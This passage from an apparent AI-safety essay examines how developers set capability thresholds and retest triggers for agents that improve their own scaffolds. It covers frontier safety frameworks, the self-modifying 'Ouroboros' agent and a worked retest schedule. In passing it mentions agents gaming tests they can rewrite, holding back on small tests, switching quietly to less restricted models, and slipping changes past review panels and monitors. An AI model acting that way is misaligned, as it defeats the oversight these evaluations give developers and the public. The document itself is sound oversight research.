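Developers often already set the alarm below the danger level. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, they currently express this safety buffer as an amount of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or a number of months. If the buffer already allows for self-elicitation, subtracting $g$ again would trigger the alarm needlessly early.

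The purpose of a safety buffer is often unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) could conclude only that a buffer mentioned in one framework "likely" allows for improvements made after training. The framework scored 25% for how well it explained this.

A margin can be large and still fail to allow for self-driven gains. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected how far OpenAI's models might advance over the next six months. At the top of the plausible range, the 97.5th percentile, the projected time horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times METR's estimate for the model itself. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

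That fivefold margin allows for measurement uncertainty and ordinary progress. If self-elicitation added the hypothetical factor of 1.5, the projection would rise to about 20 hours, using up the margin. This would not have shown that the model was dangerous, because METR did not claim that danger begins at exactly 20 hours. But METR would have needed a further argument to call the risk low.

One such argument, from METR, is that benchmark scores probably overstate the danger because agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Self-elicitation could weaken this argument in particular, because an agent that writes tools for the systems it works with may overcome some of the difficulties that lowered its performance in those settings.

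Evaluators can avoid counting a gain twice by listing what each part of the margin is for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer keeps a buffer of six months and horizons double every four months. The buffer covers an increase by a factor of $2^{6/4} = 2.8$. A net gain of 1.5 times uses 2.3 of the six months and leaves 3.7 for everything else. If the developer meant the full six months to cover progress until the next test, it needs either a larger buffer or an earlier test.

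Gains from different sources can also overlap. If engineers could double the agent's horizon after the evaluation and the agent could raise it 1.5 times on its own, the combined gain would be 3 times if the two sets of changes are independent, but 2 times if the agent would find only changes the engineers had already made. Evaluators could see which figure is closer by giving the agent the engineers' improved scaffold and letting it continue.

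Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues doubt that any fixed buffer can account for self-driven gains, because an agent can rewrite its scaffold between assessments without triggering a new one. A buffer that reached the capability ceiling they assume for frozen weights would be large enough. But nobody has measured that ceiling, so a developer can only choose a buffer that covers the gains it expects before it next tests the agent.

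### Wrong thresholds and wrong measurements

A dangerous agent can pass an evaluation because the threshold was too high or because the measured score was too low. The result looks the same in both cases, but if evaluators lower the threshold to make up for a bad measurement, the error will be corrected twice when somebody fixes the measurement.

METR found an example while checking GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven of METR's tasks had faults, such as assuming tools the agent didn't have. Removing those tasks raised the agent's estimated horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised the earlier GPT-5's by about the same proportion. When a fault affects every agent about equally, the tasks should be fixed, but the fault is no reason to expect one agent to gain more than another after deployment.

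| What went wrong | How an evaluator could tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks or scorer were faulty | The score changes when people repair them | Repair them and score the agent again |
| The evaluators used a weak scaffold | Another scaffold that already existed does better | Test with the better scaffold |
| The agent improved after the test | Its new setup beats the best setup available during the test | Lower the threshold by the net gain, or test more often |
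| Harm needs less ability than expected | An agent below $D$ can already do serious damage | Lower $D$ itself |

A self-built scaffold can owe its gain to more than one of these problems. Suppose that two of the three points the invented agent gained in rising from 52 to 55 came from printing answers in the format the scorer wanted. A repaired scorer would give the evaluators' scaffold 54, leaving a net gain of 1 and a threshold of 59. The agent would still be 5 points below the threshold. If the evaluators repaired the scorer but kept the old allowance of 3, they would compare 54 with 57 and needlessly lose two points of room.

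*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that experts should agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation, not debate them while running it. This is also a good rule for $g$, because a developer that estimates the net gain after an agent has scored close to the threshold will be tempted to choose a low figure. METR saw the same danger in revising evaluations, since a developer under pressure could build new ones to get the result it wants. A developer can instead commit in advance to a method for measuring the gain and update the number when new experiments give a different result.

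### What a lower threshold costs

Setting the threshold at 27 hours instead of 40 brings stronger safeguards, or a halt, 2.3 months sooner. The developer then has to delay or slow research that it could have used the agent for during those months. If the gain is real, though, much of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent measured at 27 hours that can raise itself to 40 is already at the danger level, and the extra months of use would not have been safe.

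Whether the agent should be free to improve itself is a separate decision. Suppose that it has the same horizon on useful and dangerous tasks before any improvement, and that its self-built tools multiply these horizons by $r_u$ and $r_d$. The threshold is then $D/r_d$, and when the alarm sounds the agent can handle useful tasks of length

$$D \times \frac{r_u}{r_d}.$$

A developer that successfully blocked all self-improvement could let the agent reach the danger level, $D$, on both useful and dangerous work. In a hypothetical case where $D$ is 40 hours and self-improvement multiplies capability by 2 on useful work and 1.2 on dangerous work, an agent that improves itself would reach 67 hours on useful work before the alarm, compared with 40 if self-improvement were blocked. If the gains were reversed, it would reach only 24 hours, and the developer would do better to block self-improvement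 and keep the higher threshold.

A general tool such as a better debugger probably raises both horizons by similar amounts, so the ratio stays close to 1. The developer then gets the same useful ability whether it blocks self-improvement or allows it, but gets it sooner by allowing it. Blocking also fails if the agent can still build a new scaffold in its project folder, because the developer has then kept a 40-hour threshold for an agent that needs a lower one.

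Uncertainty about $g$ has a cost of its own. Suppose that each month the alarm comes too late does $k$ times as much harm as each month it comes too early. The expected harm is lowest if the developer chooses a margin $m$ for which

$$\Pr(g \le m) = \frac{k}{k+1},$$

with both $g$ and $m$ measured in months of progress. If a late month is 19 times as bad, the margin should be large enough in 95% of cases. Suppose the developer's best guess is a gain of 1.5 times, but it thinks there is a 5% chance that the gain exceeds 3 times. The threshold should then be 13 hours instead of 27, which brings the alarm forward by a further four months. Better experiments that ruled out the larger gains would give most of those months back, so a developer that wants to keep using its agent has a good reason to pay for them.

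The response to an early alarm can also be fairly modest. METR recommended very cautious thresholds for its 2024 protocol partly because crossing one would often lead to a pause and a more thorough evaluation, rather than immediately to expensive safeguards. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need less of a buffer if it monitors how people use and modify a model, and can stop a risky improvement. For an agent that improves itself, the developer would review new tools and scaffold changes before the agent uses them, and test any that might raise its dangerous capabilities. The developer could then subtract only the gains that might get past the review, though it would first have to measure how often the review misses something.

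## Deciding when a deployed agent must be tested again

A lower threshold protects a developer only until the agent's gains exceed the margin, so the developer must also decide when to test again. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues claim that AI companies get the timing wrong. They accept that companies already test models with strong scaffolds, but say companies reassess mainly after training events, such as the end of a post-training run or a jump in effective compute. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between two such events, nothing prompts a new test.

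Gains as large as those on AppWorld would make an earlier score out of date, even if they eventually levelled off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that monitoring scaffold growth would cause false alarms, because an agent can keep adding tools while gaining less from each one. A changed scaffold is therefore a reason to test the agent again, but it doesn't show that the agent is dangerous. Whether companies would notice the change depends on what their policies commit them to do.

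### Triggers in published policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, requires the company to carry out its main assessment on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all public models, as well as any internal model that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

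A reporting schedule applies even when no one is training a model, but Anthropic's leaves gaps. Each report must give evaluation results for the models it covers, but the policy doesn't require the results to be new or to come from the scaffold now in use. A report may also describe the models as they stood 30 days before publication, so a change made the day after that cutoff could take up to seven months to appear in a report. The 30-day deadline for internal models starts only when the company determines that the risk has risen, which requires it to check. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI systems analyse the logs. If the logs recorded scaffold changes, the company could use them to decide when to check.

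From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. That term usually covers better prompts, tools and scaffolds as well as fine-tuning. Version 3.4 of the policy mentions this rule only in its list of past changes. The 2024 revision also replaced fixed amounts of elicitation, such as using 1% of compute for it, with a request that testers match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. An agent improving its own tools during authorised work isn't an adversary in the ordinary sense, so testers could meet that standard without considering it.

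The six-month rule had replaced a three-month rule that pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic reported that one round of evaluations finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Testing more often can therefore make the measurements worse, which matters when the gain is only a few points.

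Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it checks whether the model has become materially more capable each time a post-training run finishes. Google looks at the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may add a light version of its dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine the case for accepting the risk. An agent that rewrites its scaffold would not prompt this check, because it does so without a post-training run.

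When Google tests a model, it aims to use suitable scaffolding and inference compute, so that the result covers the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If models improve too quickly for the margin these thresholds provide, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. This approach could work for an agent that improves itself, as long as somebody measures how fast it improves between tests.

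For AI research, Google can also use its own rate of progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder at automating that research than it does. Tools that an agent built for itself would affect that rate, but anyone watching it would notice only after the tools had sped up the research.

Google's safeguards for research and misalignment risks also cover "high-risk" internal use. Once a model can discover details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight, Google promises periodic risk assessments that account for internal use, but doesn't say how often. Its yearly review covers the framework, not each model.

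OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework treats the capability found by one-time elicitation as a lower bound. The framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, when the company published a companion document about California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A training event would therefore trigger the requirement, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues would expect.

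OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to outside customers. An agent that rewrites all its tools during six months of internal use would not trigger another review under these rules. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so a monitor might notice the changes if it were designed to look for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

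METR (2025) published a sample company framework based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has headings for monitoring after release, independent outside assessors and updates to the report on each model. These updates could show that an agent has improved itself, but only if the company treats a rewritten scaffold as a change worth reporting.

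Anthropic's testing schedule and OpenAI's stage reviews don't depend on training, so companies don't always wait for a training event before retesting an agent. But neither Anthropic nor Google lists a rewritten scaffold, a stored tool or a helper model as a reason to test again.

### A scaffold that changed a thousand times

A public experiment gives some idea of how much a scaffold can change between assessments. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the core program that runs it. One copy, called Hope, ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and interacted with about 3,600 people by chat, voice, email and social media. People could report faults and suggest features, but Hope decided which changes to make and could start improvements without being asked. Its designers built it to do this, so the run isn't evidence that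 an ordinary agent would improve itself unasked.

The researchers count 1,085 self-modification commits, or saved changes to the agent's own code, and attribute 94.2% of commits to the agent. That is 6.7 changes a day. At this rate, an agent would make about 600 changes between assessments three months apart, and about 1,200 between assessments six months apart.

Many changes to a scaffold are probably minor. When people noticed that the agent Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. A more significant repair changed what Hope's own reviewers would see. Its reviews of its own code kept stopping, apparently because a model was unavailable. Hope found that the model had been given too much to read at once, so it wrote a new method for selecting the most important files.

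Each proposed change went through several steps before it took effect:

1. The software ran automatic checks, including one on the size of the code.
2. It took a fingerprint of the change, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the text.
3. A panel of language models reviewed the change against a written constitution, which the agent could not rewrite.
4. The software checked the fingerprint again, and stopped if the change had altered during review.

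If the owner chose a stricter mode, another model also reviewed the whole repository. The agent could not control the spending limit or the emergency stop.

The panel blocked 63.5% of recent attempts. If it had blocked the same share of all 1,522 reviewed attempts, only about 556 would have gone through, far fewer than the 1,085 commits. Either the panel approved a larger share of changes earlier in the run, or some commits were made without its review, as restorations of earlier versions may be. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewing models may miss the same problems as the agent.

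None of these steps measures capability, so a safe, well-written tool could pass even if it made the agent better at cyberattacks.

The paper's benchmark results don't fill this gap, because they come from frozen copies with self-editing switched off. Nobody tested Hope at intervals to see whether it was improving. The record of 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also compares Ouroboros running Claude Opus 5 with other scaffolds running other models, so it can't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Comparisons that use the same model are more informative:

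| Benchmark | Ouroboros | Scaffold built by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (655 coding problems) | 58.2% | 59.4% (Codex) |
| GAIA (research questions with tools) | 78.2% | 78.8% (Claude Code) |
| CL-Bench (learning over a series of tasks) | 0.230 | 0.186 (Claude Code) |

The net gain on coding and research questions was about zero. Ouroboros did better on CL-Bench, where it could keep a memory from one task to the next, although just leaving the history in the prompt scored 0.196. These results are weak evidence about self-improvement, because the paper doesn't separate the agent's contributions to the frozen copies from its designers' contributions. But they suggest that an evaluator should repeat tests with the agent's accumulated memory in place.

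Ouroboros ties each review to a fingerprint of the exact version of the code reviewed, so any further edit cancels the review. A developer could attach each evaluation result to a fingerprint of the agent's scaffold in the same way, so that everyone could see when the result no longer described the agent in use. With an agent like Hope, results would lapse several times a day. Nobody can run a full evaluation that often, so the developer needs a less demanding way to decide when to test again.

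### What each trigger catches and costs

| Trigger for a new test | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Gains from any source, including newly published methods | Everything until the next date | A full test even when nothing has changed |
| New affordance | More processors, longer runs, access to a stronger model | Tools built with existing access, and access nobody recorded | Low if the inventory is up to date |
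| Stored tool or helper model | Lasting changes to the agent's setup | Extra attempts and longer runs | Cheap to log, expensive to review one by one |
| Jump on a small repeated test | Gains from any source that affect those tasks | Skills outside the test, and an agent that holds back | A few hundred short runs each time |

If an agent is retested at fixed intervals, a change that comes at a random moment goes untested for half the interval on average, or three months under a six-month rule. Fixed intervals are still useful as a fallback because they don't depend on anyone noticing the change.

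The inventory of affordances can show when an agent gains a new one, but some changes are easy to overlook. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to choose its own model service could switch to a more capable or less restricted model without its users seeing any difference. They treat such a switch as requiring an audit. A provider can also replace the model behind a service the agent already uses. The developer should count the new model as a new affordance, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed.

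Agents store too many tools to test each one, but a developer could run a short test after every twenty new tools, or every three days at Hope's pace. Each new helper model should get its own test, since agents will train them less often and one may add an ability that no script could. Watching for these changes also adds computing overhead. Constantin reports a figure of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, though that monitoring has a broader purpose than spotting new tools.

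A small repeated test can respond within a week to gains from several sources. Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of attempts when the developer runs the full evaluation, and that the developer then makes 200 short attempts each week. The standard error of the weekly score is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

If the alarm is set at 47%, two standard errors above the baseline, chance alone will trigger it about once a year. An agent whose true score has risen to 50% will trigger it in about 80% of weeks, and has a 96% chance of triggering it at least once in two weeks. If the developer repeats the test after each alarm and acts only when both scores are high, it will very rarely act on a false alarm.

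Developers should always compare an agent's latest score with its score from the last full evaluation, not with last week's score. An agent that gains one point a week will be ten points better after ten weeks, but a developer who compared only neighbouring weeks would probably see nothing unusual, because the standard error of the difference between two weekly scores is about 5 points.

The agent must not learn from the test. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that a system allowed to rewrite its own tests may game them instead of improving. Even without access to the scorer, an agent with a lasting memory could recognise tasks it had seen before. The developer can avoid this by copying the agent with all its current tools and notes into a sealed environment, running the test there and deleting the copy. Wiping the notes beforehand would also prevent recognition, but it would remove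 part of what the developer needs to measure.

These triggers work best together. A new affordance or a batch of stored tools should prompt the small test, and a confirmed jump on that test should prompt a full one. Some new affordances, such as many more GPUs, should prompt a full test immediately, because the small test is too short to show what an agent would build with them over several weeks.

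### A schedule for the speech-recognition agent

Suppose the company has now tested its hypothetical speech-recognition agent with everything the agent is permitted to use. The agent has a time horizon of 20 hours on tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, and a horizon of 40 hours or more would be dangerous. The company pessimistically estimates that the agent can lengthen its own horizon by 15% a month. A full test takes half a month, and installing stronger safeguards takes another month.

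Let $H$ be the measured horizon, $D$ the danger level and $\rho$ the monthly rate of improvement. The next full test has to begin within

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(D/H)}{\ln(1+\rho)} - t_{\text{test}} - t_{\text{safeguards}}$$

months. Here that is $5.0 - 0.5 - 1.0 = 3.5$ months, or 15 weeks. This calculation uses the same margin as a lowered threshold, so the company shouldn't subtract the expected gain a second time.

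| Week | What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The full test gives a horizon of 20 hours | Schedules the next one for week 15 and starts weekly small tests, with a baseline of 40% |
| 3 | The agent saves its twentieth new tool | Runs an extra small test, which gives 42%, and takes no further action |
| 5 | Operators ask to raise its limit from 16 GPUs to 64 | Refuses for now, because no test has covered 64 |
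| 8 | The weekly score is 49%, and a repeat gives 50% | Begins a full test on a copy of the agent |
| 10 | The full test gives a horizon of 30 hours | Starts installing stronger safeguards |

The agent improved much faster than the pessimistic estimate. It went from 20 hours to 30 in eight weeks, which is about 25% growth a month, and at that pace it would pass 40 hours during week 14. If the company had relied on the fixed interval alone, it would have started the next test in week 15, when the agent would already have been at about 43 hours. If the week-8 test had shown 26 hours instead, the agent would have been improving as fast as the company had assumed, and the company could have kept the week-15 date.

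Even with the early test, the safeguards would not be ready until shortly after the agent reached the danger level, because the result arrives in week 10 and the safeguards take another month. The company can gain time by restoring the scaffold it copied in week 8 and blocking the agent from saving or running new tools until the safeguards are in place. This slows the research, but the latest test result then applies to the agent in use.

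The formula assumes steady growth, but a newly trained helper model could cause a sudden jump. The interval also shrinks as the agent improves. With growth of 15% a month, the interval reaches zero at a measured horizon of 32 hours. After that, the company has to install safeguards without waiting for another test.

Suppose a full test costs \$60,000 and a small one \$1,000. Full tests every 15 weeks would cost about \$208,000 a year, and weekly small tests would add \$52,000. Monthly full tests would cost \$720,000 a year and keep the testers busy for about half of it. The testers would then have less time to improve their elicitation, as happened under Anthropic's three-month rule.
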